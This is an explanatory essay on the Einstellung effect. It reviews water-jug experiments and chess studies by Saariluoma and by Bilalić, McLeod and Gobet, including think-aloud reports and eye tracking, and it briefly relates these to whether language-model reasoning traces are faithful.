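# Chess experts who report searching while their eyes stay on a familiar plan, and what this suggests about AI reasoning traces

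## Familiar solutions, chess skill and three records of thinking

The Einstellung effect, also called the mental set effect, is the failure to find a better solution to a problem because a familiar one came to mind first. *Einstellung* is German for "attitude" or "setting". The effect occurs in experts as well as beginners. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave expert chess players a position with a well-known checkmate and a quicker, less familiar one. After finding the well-known mate, the players reported that they were looking for something better, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the parts of the board relevant to the mate they had already found.

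A related question arises about language models, many of which write out pages of reasoning before they answer. When a model writes that it is considering another approach, is it actually doing so? The chess experiments come first because the researchers could check the players' reports against other evidence.

### Luchins's water jugs

The American psychologist Abraham Luchins published the classic demonstration in 1942. He asked people to imagine three empty jugs of fixed capacity and to measure out an exact amount of water by filling jugs to the brim and pouring from one into another. In one problem the jugs held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target was 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jug once, and then fill the 3-unit jug from it twice:

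127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

Luchins's volunteers solved five problems in a row by this method. Then they had to measure out 20 units using jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units. The same method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does a single subtraction (23 − 3 = 20). Bilalić and McLeod (2014) use this pair of sums in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, an article for general readers, to show how obvious the overlooked answer was.

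A problem like this, which both the familiar solution and the better one will solve, is called a two-solution problem. Luchins followed it with a one-solution problem, which looks much the same but which only the short method solves. *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006), a Japanese paper on the jug task, reprints his original list, in which the jugs for this problem hold 28, 76 and 3 units and the target is 25. The trained method gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, while the short method gives the correct answer, 28 − 3 = 25.

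According to the summary in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), over 80% of the participants missed the shorter method in the two-solution problems. On the one-solution problem, 64% failed, compared with only 5% of a control group that had skipped the practice problems.

The 64% is the more informative figure, because the people who failed the one-solution problem had no working answer and still could not find a subtraction that nearly everyone in the control group found. Someone who solved a two-solution problem the long way had a correct answer and no sign that a shorter way existed, so they may never have looked for one.

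In *On Being Wertheimer's Student*, a 1993 talk, Luchins recalled that a professor on his thesis committee said differences as large as the ones he had found were impossible. Luchins repeated the experiment in one of the professor's own classes and asked for a show of hands. Most of the students had used the roundabout method. The professor was amazed but still insisted that some uncontrolled variable must be responsible.

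Later work confirms the effect but suggests that the 64% figure is not fixed. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 American undergraduates between 0 and 40 practice problems before the test. With no practice, 76% used the short method on both of the first two-solution problems. After five practice problems, the number Luchins used, 27% did, and after ten, nobody did. Every student in the five-problem and ten-problem groups still solved the one-solution problem. Failure on it became common only with heavy practice, as the success rate fell to 75% after 20 problems and 43% after 40. The groups were small, averaging about 14 people, so the individual percentages are rough. Still, a little practice was enough to keep students from using a shorter method when the familiar one worked, but it took much more practice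 before they failed a problem that the familiar method couldn't solve.

### Why chess suits the question

Solving five jug problems doesn't make someone an expert, and in 2008 it was still an open question whether real expertise makes people more or less prone to the effect. The psychologist Robert Sternberg had warned that experts can become entrenched in one way of seeing things. Research on chess memory suggested the opposite, because a larger and more finely sorted stock of patterns should give a player more options.

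Earlier experiments had not settled the question. In one, bridge experts adapted less well than novices to the deeper rule changes. In another, waitresses and bartenders judged the water level in a tilted glass less accurately than people who had served fewer drinks, though a more controlled replication found the reverse. Bilalić and colleagues object that these studies tested experts outside their field, because bridge with new rules is a different game and carrying drinks is not practice at judging angles.

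Chess lets researchers test experts in their own field and measure their skill. Every tournament player has an Elo rating, computed from results against other rated players. In these studies the scale has a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200, so researchers can state how far above average a player is.

| Level | Elo rating | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Class C | 1400–1600 | 0 |
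| Class B | 1600–1800 | 1 |
| Class A | 1800–2000 | 2 |
| Candidate Master | 2000–2200 | 3 |
| Master | 2200–2400 | 4 |
| International Master | 2400–2500 | 5 |
| Grandmaster | above 2500 | more than 5 |

The usual Elo formula converts rating differences into expected results. A player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a gap of three standard deviations, or 600 points, the expected score is about 0.03, so the weaker player almost never wins. This scale makes it possible to measure how much the effect reduces playing strength, which was not possible in the jug experiments.

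Strong players also know many of the same patterns, so experimenters don't need to train them first. Most of these experiments use the smothered mate, which players learn early. White sacrifices the queen, the strongest piece, to force a black piece onto the black king's last escape square. A knight then checkmates the king, which is trapped by its own pieces.

Chess notation names each square by a letter (a to h, left to right from White's side) and a number (1 to 8, counting away from White). K, Q, R and N stand for king, queen, rook and knight; x marks a capture, + a check and # checkmate. In the position that Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet used, the smothered mate takes five moves:

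1. Qe6+ Kh8. The queen gives check along a diagonal, and the king steps into the corner.
2. Nf7+ Kg8. The knight gives check, and the king steps back.
3. Nh6+ Kh8. As the knight leaves f7 it reopens the queen's diagonal, so that queen and knight both give check at once. The king has to move, and returns to the corner.
4. Qg8+ Rxg8. The queen moves right next to the king. The king cannot take her, because the knight guards that square, so the rook must.
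5. Nf7#. The rook now fills the king's last escape square, and no black piece can capture the knight.

The smothered mate works only if White's knight is safe on f7. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, a short review of their own experiments, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) explain that they prevented this mate by moving one black bishop from c6 to h5, where it guards f7. A quicker mate in three moves works in both positions. The chess version therefore has its own two-solution and one-solution problems, which differ only in the position of that bishop.

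### Saariluoma's experiments

The idea of using the smothered mate came from the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma, who published his experiments in 1990. In one of them, 12 players first solved four positions by smothered mate. The next position allowed the smothered mate again, but also two shorter mates. Ten of the 12 missed both shorter mates. Saariluoma then had half the players practise one of the shorter mates and half the other, and showed them the same position again. They found the shorter mate they had practised and overlooked the other. By his account, the exceptions were a master who escaped the effect the first time and a grandmaster who saw both alternatives.

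The Independent's *Chess* column once printed a position from this research. The smothered mate there follows the same moves as above and takes five. The quicker mate shares its first two moves, but on move three the knight captures on d8 with check instead of going to h6, and the queen mates on e8 a move later. Captures with check are among the first things a player examines. Yet when reasonably good players were asked whether a faster mate existed, they usually looked a little longer and said no, and some strong players still denied it after the experimenter told them there was one. The column gives no numbers, so it is little more than an illustration.

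A further experiment compared two matched groups of six players. The first group saw positions with a familiar solution and a better one. They chose the better solution 11% of the time and the familiar one 67% of the time. The second group saw nearly the same positions, with one piece changed so that the familiar solution failed, and found the better solution 69% of the time. Saariluoma concluded that the better solutions were not too hard for these players, and that the familiar ones had kept the first group from seeing them.

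One influential theory of memory explains why players think of the familiar solution first. It holds that they store positions as clusters of pieces, called chunks, with useful moves attached. Players who have seen a motif in hundreds of games have stored it with many different surroundings, so almost any suitable position will bring it to mind. A rare motif has fewer cues and takes longer to recall. The theory does not by itself explain why a player who then looks for the second solution would fail to find it.

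Saariluoma's design could not settle that either. Bilalić and colleagues point out that he never gave the players who had missed a shorter solution a follow-up problem with only one solution. Some of them may not have known the motif. His matched groups make this less likely on average, but with six people in each, they are weak evidence about any particular player. Only three of his players had ratings above 2100. In the smothered-mate experiment, he had also told them to find a checkmate as fast as possible, so a player who stopped at the first mate was following his instructions.

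The speed instruction is the most serious of these for studying what people say about their own thinking. If players have no reason to search, they produce no description of a search to compare with anything else. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet therefore asked for the *shortest* win and set no time limit in their first experiment. They also gave the one-solution version to everyone who had missed the quicker mate, and all of those players then found it.

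### Saying, looking and finding

With that design a researcher can set what a player says beside where the player looks and what the player finds.

The spoken record is a think-aloud report, which is what a person says while solving a problem. A retrospective report is given afterwards and depends on memory. Talking could change the thinking, but Blech, Gaschler and Bilalić (2020), in *Why do people fail to see simple solutions*, tested this with water jug problems and found the Einstellung effect equally large in people who spoke and people who worked in silence. The recordings also showed that, on the final problem, where the practised method no longer worked, people who showed the effect kept trying variations of that method.

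A person doing these sums aloud names the jugs, so a listener can hear the effect in the speech. The remark "I am looking for something shorter" describes the speaker's activity without showing any of its steps, so a listener cannot check it. Bilalić and McLeod had this problem with their chess players, whose reports gave no clue to why they could not find the quicker mate. In 2007 the researchers turned to an infrared camera that tracks the eyes.

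In eye tracking, a fixation is a brief pause of the eye on one place. (Much of the literature on problem solving also uses the word for being mentally stuck, but here it refers only to the eye.) A dwell is one or more consecutive fixations within a region, such as a chess square, before the eye leaves it. Researchers can use these measures to work out what share of the time a player spent looking at the squares that matter for each solution. The method is attractive because the player does not have to describe anything, but it cannot show everything the player is thinking about. Some experts can play several games at once without seeing any board, so they can evidently think about squares they are not looking at.

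The simplest record is the solution the player announces, right or wrong, in the two-solution and one-solution versions of the problem. A player who misses the quicker mate in the two-solution version but finds it in the one-solution version was able to see it all along. The announced solution alone does not show whether the player who missed it searched in the wrong place or barely searched.

Language models also leave records. They produce text piece by piece, and many current models write at length before they give an answer. This preliminary text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, often reads like a think-aloud report, with remarks about checking a step or trying another method. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what actually determined the answer. It is separate from correctness, since a trace can be unfaithful even when every step is sound, if something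 missing from the trace determined the answer.

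## Think-aloud experiments with a familiar mate and a shorter one

In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) used the smothered-mate position to test whether stronger players are more or less prone to the Einstellung effect. For the first of three experiments, they recruited 58 players from chess clubs in Oxford, Tuzla and Sarajevo and from the 2003 Bosnian team championship. Thirty-four were experts, ranging from candidate masters to grandmasters, and the other 24 were Class A, B and C players.

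Bilalić and colleagues saw the players one at a time in a quiet room, showed them the position on a laptop and recorded them on tape as they thought aloud. The experts began with the two-solution problem and had no time limit. They were asked for the shortest win because both mates are forced, and a player looking only for the "best" move could reasonably have considered them equally good. Experts who missed the shorter mate then saw the one-solution problem. The weaker players saw only the one-solution problem, and their results show how hard the shorter mate is to find when the smothered mate doesn't work.

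### The two mates on the board

Both mates begin with the same queen check, 1. Qe6+, and the same reply, 1... Kh8. (If the king goes to f8 instead, White's knight mates at once by taking the pawn on h7.) The smothered mate continues with the knight check 2. Nf7+ and takes five moves. The shorter one continues with the queen move 2. Qh6, and White mates on move three whatever Black does.

The white queen is safe after 2. Qh6, though the move looks like a blunder at first because a black pawn on g7 seems able to take the queen. That pawn blocks the diagonal from White's bishop on b2 to the black king, now on h8, so capturing the queen would illegally expose the king to the bishop. The queen threatens to take the pawn on h7 with checkmate, since the knight on g5 would protect it there.

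Black has one free move but no good way to use it. Moving a rook to d7 doesn't defend h7, because the g7 pawn stands in between, and White plays 3. Qxh7#. If the king steps back to g8, the pawn could then legally take the queen, but it is White's turn, and White plays 3. Qxg7# with the bishop protecting the queen.

The black bishop on c6 plays no part in these lines. On h5 it guards f7, which stops the smothered mate. The shorter mate doesn't need a knight on f7, and the two new defences the bishop gains on h5 both fail. If it goes to g6 to guard h7, the queen mates on g7 instead. If it blocks the first check on f7, the queen takes it with check and mates on g7 a move later.

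The two lines probably differ in more than familiarity. Every white move in the smothered mate is a check, which leaves Black few replies and makes the sequence easy to calculate. The key move of the shorter mate is not a check and appears to give away the queen. Bilalić and colleagues also point out that the lines separate only at move two, so a player has to recognise the shorter mate in an imagined position.

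### What the players found and said

| Level | Average rating | Two-solution problem | One-solution problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 2554 | 6 of 6 (100%) | not shown |
| International master | 2443 | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 3 |
| Master | 2305 | 2 of 11 (18%) | 9 of 9 |
| Candidate master | 2129 | 0 of 11 (0%) | 11 of 11 |
| Class A | 1895 | not shown | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Class B | 1677 | not shown | 1 of 8 (13%) |
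| Class C | 1506 | not shown | 0 of 8 (0%) |

Stronger players did better on the two-solution problem. All 23 experts who missed the shorter mate found it once the smothered mate no longer worked, so it was within their ability. The researchers also gave the two-solution problem to some players below candidate master. None found the shorter mate, so knowing less did not help them.

Only six grandmasters took part, and all of them found the shorter mate. Bilalić and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of all the experts. It estimates that a grandmaster rated 2550 has a 64% chance of finding the shorter mate, compared with 32% for an international master rated 2450 and 1% for a candidate master rated 2150. If the true chance were 64%, all six grandmasters would find it about 7% of the time, so the experiment doesn't establish that grandmasters are immune to the influence of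 the familiar mate.

On the tapes, every expert noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter one. Among those who succeeded, the median time from seeing the smothered mate to finding the shorter one was 7 seconds for grandmasters, 9 for international masters and 10 for masters. Those who failed stopped after a median of 9 seconds (international masters) or 8 seconds (masters and candidate masters) and said that the smothered mate was the shortest.

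The stronger players therefore appear to have succeeded by finding more in the same few seconds, not by searching longer, although some of these medians come from two or three people.

### How much skill the familiar mate cost

To measure the effect, Bilalić and colleagues looked for weaker players who did as well on the one-solution problem as the experts had done on the two-solution problem. Both groups had to find the same three-move mate, but only the experts had a working longer mate to distract them. International masters (50%) did about as well as Class A players (63%), masters (18%) about as well as Class B players (13%), and candidate masters the same as Class C players (both 0%). Each pair is three standard deviations apart on the rating scale, and the actual gaps between the groups' average ratings were 548, 628 and 623 points.

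The three matches are uncertain because each group had only between six and 11 members. McAbee (2018), in *Open Science and the Reproducibility Crisis*, lists small samples among the standing problems of research on expertise. International masters succeeded in three of six attempts, so a 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from about 12% to 88%. For Class A players, who succeeded in five of eight, it runs from about 25% to 92%. The international masters' true success rate might have matched that of Class B players, which would make their loss four standard deviations, or they might have lost much less than three.

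The equal scores of candidate masters and Class C players are even less informative, because both groups scored zero. Candidate masters would have matched any group too weak to find the mate, including beginners. The weaker players may also have spent time on the smothered mate before they saw that the bishop stopped it. If that lowered their scores, the estimate of the experts' loss is too small.

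The standard deviation of 200 points is a theoretical value. Vaci and Bilalić (2016), in *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology*, describe the German federation's records of more than 130,000 players, including hobby players, whose ratings on a nearly identical scale have a standard deviation of 369. By that measure, a gap of 600 points is about 1.6 standard deviations rather than 3. The difference in strength is still very large, but it is safer to express it in rating points.

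A more serious weakness is that the players could stop whenever they liked. On the two-solution problem, candidate masters stopped looking for a shorter mate after a median of 8 seconds. On the one-solution problem, where the shorter mate was the only answer, they took 120 seconds on average to find it. Masters took 44 seconds and international masters 23. The one-solution times include discovering that the smothered mate no longer worked, and they are averages rather than medians, so the comparison is rough. Still, a player who needs two minutes to find a mate will seldom find it in eight seconds, even without a familiar mate as a distraction.

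Having just worked on the two-solution problem may have slowed these players down. In their 2010 review, Bilalić and colleagues compare two groups of experts of similar strength on the one-solution problem. Those who had already worked on the two-solution problem needed 78 seconds, while those who had not needed 37. They take this as a sign that the familiar idea keeps distracting players even after it has stopped working. But even the group that came to the problem fresh took much longer than 8 seconds.

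The loss of about 600 points could have at least two causes. The smothered mate may have kept players from seeing the shorter mate. It also gave them a correct checkmate to announce, after which they had little reason to keep searching. Bilalić and colleagues acknowledge this second point when they note that nothing in the position shows that the familiar answer is inadequate. Grandmasters and candidate masters searched for equally long, so patience can't be the reason grandmasters did better, but it may be one reason candidate masters did so much better on the one-solution problem.

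Other strong players greatly underestimated this effect. The researchers showed both mates to 12 experts, with an average rating of 2231, and asked what percentage of players at each level would find the shorter one. The experts predicted 86% of international masters, 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters, but the actual figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. One expert told the researchers to find a harder problem, because "No Master would miss" the shorter mate. The experts had already been shown the answer, which makes a solution look easier, but their error still suggests that experts can't rely on their own sense of what they would notice.

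### Looking for the best move

The smothered mate is an unusually memorable pattern, and tournament players are rarely told to find the shortest win. The second experiment therefore used more ordinary positions and asked for the best move. Its five problems, three from Saariluoma's collection and two new, each had a two-solution and a one-solution version. In most of them, a familiar move gave White a clear advantage and a less familiar move gave a larger one. Players now had to choose between them at the first move, so they could see the choice on the actual board.

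In one position, for example, White can check with the knight on f8 and win at least a rook for a minor piece, which would delight most players. White can also sacrifice the queen for a pawn on h6 and mate two moves later: 1. Qxh6+ Kxh6 2. g5+ Kh7 3. Rh4#.

A new group of 36 experts, 12 at each of three levels, had up to five minutes per problem and again thought aloud. After attempting all five two-solution problems, they received the one-solution versions of any they had missed, and solved all of these. The 24 weaker players from the first experiment were the comparison group. The average success rates on the four harder problems were as follows.

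| Experts, two-solution problems | Success | Weaker players, one-solution problems | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| International masters and grandmasters | 92% | Class A | 91% |
| Masters | 69% | Class B | 66% |
| Candidate masters | 35% | Class C | 47% |

The gap of about three standard deviations appears again. This experiment gives better evidence than the first, since each group made several attempts on different positions and no pair is at zero. The groups are still small, and four attempts by one player are weaker evidence than attempts by four players. The same 12 judges were again too optimistic, predicting 97%, 89% and 73%, though they were nearly right about the strongest group.

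The fifth problem was easier. All the experts found its best move even with the familiar one available, but fewer than half of the Class C players did. The effect therefore depends on how hard the better solution is for the player to find, so a candidate master can be as flexible on an easy problem as a grandmaster is on a hard one.

Difficulty also affected the strongest players. In the third problem, the familiar move was to capture a pawn on h7 with the rook, which loses by force. The best move was a quiet queen move to h2, and a quarter of the international masters and grandmasters missed it. The published figures combine the two titles, so it is unclear how many of those who missed it were grandmasters.

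In these recordings, unlike those of the first experiment, some players saw the best move immediately. International masters and grandmasters did so in 50% of their attempts on the four harder problems, masters in 25% and candidate masters in 9%. To test whether the strongest players succeeded only because they never had a familiar idea to overcome, Bilalić and colleagues set the immediate successes aside. On the three problems where anyone had seen the best move at once, international masters and grandmasters found it later in 11 of the remaining 12 attempts, masters in 13 of 24, and candidate masters in 11 of 32.

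Every player who chose the familiar move had first looked for a better one. As before, successful and unsuccessful players searched for about the same length of time. The median was 9.5 seconds for successful international masters and grandmasters and 9 seconds for unsuccessful ones. For masters the medians were 12 and 13 seconds, and for candidate masters 20 and 22.

### A plan that players named and rejected

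In the third experiment, the players' knowledge of an opening gave them a reason to reject a plan. Bilalić and colleagues chose 12 specialists in one opening line (five grandmasters, four masters and three candidate masters) and gave them three positions in turn, with ten minutes for each. In the first, Black's right plan is to push a pawn to g5. The second is identical except that White's bishop stands on e2 instead of d3. Specialists know that pushing to g5 is bad in the second position and that Black should push a pawn to b5 instead. All 12 solved both positions.

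The third position kept the bishop on e2 but moved a white knight from d4 to b3. The knight could have gone from d4 to f3 to contest the squares Black needs, but it can't reach f3 in time from b3. The push to g5 is good again, even though the warning sign is still on the board. Four of the five grandmasters found the push, but none of the seven other players did.

Most of the players mentioned the right plan and then dismissed it as bad, so their think-aloud reports contain a specific alternative and a judgement of it, not just a statement that they were searching. These players misjudged the plan, whereas those who missed the shorter mate in the first experiment never got as far as evaluating it. The grandmasters who succeeded had considered the other plans too, found them unsatisfactory and come back to the push for a closer look.

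The cognitive scientist who writes the blog *Science of Chess* finds this experiment less satisfying than the others because it had only 12 participants and depended on chess knowledge so specialised that it is hard to connect with general mental processes. The result also comes from a single critical position. The experiment adds little evidence that skill protects against the effect, but it is the only one of the three in which a grandmaster clearly failed. In their article for general readers, Bilalić and colleagues likewise write that even grandmasters failed when the situation was tricky enough.

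### Why the familiar solution comes first

Bilalić and colleagues describe two stages. Memory first supplies a solution, and the player then quickly searches for a better one. They compare three theories of how the first stage works.

- Chunking theory, in which players store clusters of pieces with useful moves attached, has a successor in template theory. Templates are larger patterns with open slots for details that vary from game to game.
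- ACT-R, a general model of the mind, contains production rules of the form "if the position has these features, try this move". A rule grows stronger each time it succeeds, and the strongest matching rule wins.
- Instance theory holds that people store every past encounter separately. When a new problem appears, the stored cases race each other, and also race against slower step-by-step calculation. A common motif has more runners in the race.

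The first experiment can't distinguish between the three explanations, because they all predict that the smothered mate will come to mind first, quickly and with little effort. They can also all explain why the best players found the shorter mate soon afterwards. A grandmaster may have finer patterns for it, a stronger rule or more stored examples.

The second experiment is more informative because the strongest players often saw the supposedly less familiar move first. If retrieval depended only on how often a solution has worked or how many examples a player has stored, the more common solution should normally come to mind first. The result is easier to explain with template theory, in which a small detail of the position can call up a rare pattern that fits it exactly. Bilalić and colleagues add that players remember positions less well when an experimenter shifts part of the board or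 shows it in mirror image, which suggests that players store the exact squares of the pieces.

This favours template theory only slightly. Gobet, one of the three authors, helped to develop it, and the paper concedes that the other two theories could accommodate the result with more precise patterns or a rule for matching similar cases. The researchers also did not measure how often each player had met each motif. They chose as "familiar" the solutions that an average player would be more likely to spot. A grandmaster may have practised the queen sacrifice as often as the knight check. If so, all three theories predict that the sacrifice will sometimes come to mind first.

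In the first experiment the grandmasters, like everyone else, thought of the smothered mate first, so they did not succeed by thinking of the better solution first. *Science of Chess* suggests that players at the highest level might have a larger stock of patterns, a better ability to suppress an easy answer, or stronger motivation. The search times count against motivation, at least if it means willingness to look for longer, but they can't distinguish between the other two.

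The second stage is much less clear, and Bilalić and colleagues admit that they leave the workings of the search partly unspecified. They suppose that in so short a time the candidate moves must also come from memory, with only brief calculation to check them. That could explain why a grandmaster finds 2. Qh6 within seconds, but it doesn't explain what a candidate master was considering during the eight seconds before giving up.

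## Where players looked while they said they were searching

Tape recordings could not show what the candidate masters considered before they gave up, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave the smothered-mate position to new candidate masters and tracked their eyes. They published the results in *Cognition* in 2008. Five players received the two-solution problem, according to a 2014 article for general readers by Bilalić and colleagues, and a separate group received the one-solution problem. Bilalić and colleagues report in their 2010 review that nobody in the first group found the shorter mate and everybody in the second group did.

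Candidate masters were a safe choice because none of the 11 in the first think-aloud experiment had found the shorter mate, so the researchers could expect new ones to miss it too. The five new players' failures alone would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 50%, but adding the earlier 11 gives 0 out of 16, which makes a rate above about 20% unlikely. However, no grandmasters took part, so the study can't show whether players who escape the effect look at the board differently.

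### From eye movements to percentages

An infrared camera recorded which squares each player looked at and for how long. The researchers picked out two sets of crucial squares, which mattered for only one of the two mates. These were f7, g8 and g5 for the familiar mate, and b2, h6, h7 and g7 for the shorter one. Neither set included e6, where the queen gives the first check in both mates.

For any period, the measure is a simple fraction:

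share of looking time = time spent looking at the squares in a set ÷ total looking time in the period

Suppose that in ten seconds a player looks at g8 for two seconds, f7 for one second and h7 for half a second. The familiar mate's share is then 30% (g8 and f7), the shorter mate's share is 5% (h7), and the other 65% goes to squares outside both sets.

The researchers divided each player's attempt into six periods so that fast and slow players could contribute to the same curve. They treated the first 10 seconds and the last 5 seconds before the announced answer as separate periods, and split the time between them into quarters. Each quarter lasts 5 seconds for a player who took 35 seconds, and 20 seconds for one who took 95.

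These periods are all timed relative to the start of the problem and the final announcement, not to the moment when a player noticed the smothered mate. Bilalić and colleagues report that the players noticed it quickly, so the later periods should fall within the search for a shorter mate. The first ten seconds probably include both recognising the familiar mate and starting to look for another.

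The two sets of squares are also less separate than their definition suggests, as the moves themselves show.

| Square | Set | Role in the smothered mate | Role in the shorter mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| f7 | Familiar | The knight gives check and later mate here | None |
| g8 | Familiar | White sacrifices the queen here | The king can retreat here |
| g5 | Familiar | The knight starts here | The knight protects the queen on h7 from here |
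| b2 | Shorter | None | The bishop here stops the g7 pawn from taking the queen |
| h6 | Shorter | The knight moves here for the double check | The queen moves here |
| h7 | Shorter | A pawn here helps to trap the king | The queen can mate here |
| g7 | Shorter | A pawn here helps to trap the king | The queen mates here if the king retreats |

Only the squares f7 and b2 clearly belong to just one of the two mates. A player going through the smothered mate again may look at h6, which counts towards the shorter mate, and a player who has found the shorter mate has reason to check the knight on g5, which counts towards the smothered mate. The black king also starts on g8, so any glance at the king raises the smothered mate's share.

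The measure is still useful despite these overlaps, because the researchers used the same squares for both groups and the two positions differ only in the place of one bishop. Because of the overlaps, though, the difference between the groups is more informative than either group's percentages alone. A look at b2, which is far from the black king, would be the clearest sign that a player was considering the shorter mate, but the curves combine b2 with the other three squares.

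### The two curves

Players in the two-solution group kept looking at the familiar mate's squares throughout the attempt, even while they believed they were looking for alternatives, and paid little attention to the shorter mate's squares. Players in the one-solution group at first divided their looking time equally between squares involved in the solution and other squares. Shortly before they announced the shorter mate, they began to concentrate on its squares.

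In their 2014 article, Bilalić and colleagues give a different account of the start of the one-solution attempts, in which the players first looked at the squares of the smothered mate, realised that it would not work and then turned to other squares. The two descriptions overlap, since players who divide their attention equally do look at the familiar squares, but only the article implies that players looked mainly at those squares at first. The review is probably the better guide because it describes the curves period by period.

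The graph's scale ends at 50% in the review and at 40% in a simplified version in the 2014 article. Unless some points lie off the scale, the five players spent, on average, no more than about 40% of their time looking at the three squares of the familiar mate. If they spent 40% there and another 10% on the shorter mate's squares, they spent the other half looking elsewhere.

That is hard to reconcile with the best-known description of the result. In the 2014 article, Bilalić and colleagues write that the players "did not actually shift their gaze away" from the smothered mate's squares. The updated online version, Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, keeps this sentence but softens another, in which people under the effect were "literally blind" to certain details. In the new wording, they "literally do not see" them.

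The sentence about gaze could still be nearly right, because the smothered mate also involves squares outside both sets, such as e2, where the queen starts, and h8, where the king goes. If most of the remaining time went to those squares, the players' eyes did stay on the familiar mate. If it went to other pieces and possible moves, the players may have been considering several wrong alternatives. We can't tell from the two shares which happened.

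Heather Sheridan, a psychologist who later ran her own eye-tracking study of chess players, and Rick Lahaye, a chess coach, give a more careful description in *Psychological warfare and Einstellung effect (1)* (2014). They write that while the players reported searching for something new, they spent "a large percentage of time" on squares that belonged to the familiar solution. The curves support that much, and they also support a caption to the 2014 article, which says the players spent far more time on the familiar mate's squares than on those of the shorter mate.

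So the five players spent little time on the squares they needed for this alternative, but they may have examined others. A player who spent ten seconds on a hopeless rook move on the other side of the board would have been searching, though badly, without adding to either curve.

The late rise in the one-solution group is weaker evidence than it looks. A player who has just thought of moving the queen to h6 will naturally check h7, g7 and perhaps the bishop on b2 before announcing the mate. The two-solution players never had that idea, so they had nothing to check on those squares. Some of the late difference between the groups may therefore result from finding the mate rather than explain how the players found it.

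The earlier periods are more useful. Before they were ready to answer, the one-solution players gave the two kinds of square equal attention, while the two-solution players favoured the familiar ones. Since the two positions differed only in where one bishop stood, this suggests that having a working smothered mate on the board changed where players looked. But the two-solution group had five players, so one who stared at g8 could raise the group's average noticeably.

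### What the players said

All five players said they had looked for a shorter mate after spotting the smothered mate, and then insisted that the smothered mate was the quickest. When the researchers gave them the one-solution problem, they found the three-move mate. The researchers then told them the same mate had been possible on the previous board.

They were shocked. One player said this was impossible: "It is a different problem; it must be." He added that he would have noticed such a simple solution. The problem was different, because a bishop had moved, but the move did not affect the shorter mate. His confidence resembles that of the 12 experts in the think-aloud study, who predicted that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter mate.

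The players' disbelief on learning the answer makes it unlikely that they were only pretending to search, since someone who knew he had barely tried would have less reason to be astonished. But their disbelief doesn't show in detail what they did during the search.

It is also unclear when the players said they were searching. In the review, Bilalić and colleagues write that the players "said that they looked" for a shorter solution, which could mean they said so during the attempt or afterwards. According to their 2014 article, the players said it during the search. Only a remark made at the time could be matched to eye movements from the same few seconds. The curves don't show such a match in either case, because they average over whole periods and all the players in a group.

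Even with perfect timing, a claim as general as "searching" would be hard to contradict. A player who kept returning to the smothered mate, hoping to save a move, would still be searching. This would even be sensible here, since both mates begin with the same queen check and the same king move. A player who started from those moves could easily keep looking at f7 and g8. The eye movements are better evidence that the search was narrow than that the players weren't searching.

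### Thirty-seven seconds

The group that had already attempted the two-solution problem took 78 seconds on the one-solution problem, while the other group took 37. In their review, Bilalić and colleagues remark that this looks paradoxical at first, because the slower group knew the position better. They attribute the delay to lingering distraction by the smothered mate.

Another possible explanation is that the slower players had just searched a nearly identical position and concluded that it contained no shorter mate. That gave them some reason not to search the same ground again, at least until they understood what the new bishop move had changed. The earlier problem would still have hurt their performance, but through a mistaken conclusion, which wouldn't require any continuing pull on the eyes.

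The size of the delay is also uncertain. In the think-aloud study by Bilalić and colleagues, candidate masters who had just missed the shorter mate averaged 120 seconds, 42 more than the comparable group here. Talking aloud may have slowed the earlier players, but these two groups had the same recent experience and still differed by as much as the 41-second delay attributed to that experience.

The number 37 appears again in the 2014 article, but there it is the average time after which the five players on the *two-solution* problem insisted that the smothered mate was the quickest. Both statements could be true by coincidence, but a mix-up seems more likely. The review is the safer source because it compares 37 seconds with 78, describes the first as about half the second, and explains the difference.

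The choice matters for the objection that candidate masters in the think-aloud study gave up too soon. If the two-solution players spent 37 seconds on the problem, they worked on it for as long as fresh players needed to find the shorter mate in the other version, so giving up early would be a poor explanation for their failure. If the 37 seconds applies only to the fresh players, we can infer from how the researchers divided the attempts only that the two-solution players took more than 15 seconds. That total includes the time they needed to spot the smothered mate, so the objection still has some force.

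### The attention loop

Bilalić and colleagues explain the players' failure as a loop that begins when a player recognises something familiar.

1. The player recognises the pattern of the smothered mate. This activates a schema, which is stored knowledge about how to deal with a certain kind of situation.
2. The schema directs attention towards the parts of the board that matter for the smothered mate and away from the rest.
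3. The player therefore picks up mostly information that fits the smothered mate. Other information goes unnoticed, or the player notices it and discards it.
4. What the player has noticed strengthens the belief that the smothered mate is the right answer. The schema stays active, and the process returns to the second step.

Bilalić and colleagues call this a "self-fulfilling circle" in the manuscript of the review. It would explain how players can search sincerely and still end up more convinced of their first idea. The evidence is stronger for some of its steps than for others.

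The first step has good support, since every player noticed the smothered mate quickly and the think-aloud recordings showed the same thing. The evidence for the second is the difference in looking time between the two groups. It shows that the familiar mate's presence affected where players looked, but the schema may not have acted on attention directly. The shorter mate may never have come to mind, leaving players no reason to look at h6 or b2. Their eye movements would then be a result of the failure, not its cause. Removing the smothered mate changed both where players looked and whether they succeeded, so the comparison can't show which change produced the other. A more direct test would be to draw players' eyes to b2 or h6 and count how many then found the mate.

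The two possibilities in the third step also need different evidence. A player who never looks at h6 has probably not considered putting the queen there. Another player might glance at h6, see that the g7 pawn seems able to take the queen, and reject the move in half a second. Both would spend little time looking at the shorter mate's squares, but a detailed think-aloud report could tell them apart, as it did in the opening experiment, where players named the right plan and dismissed it.

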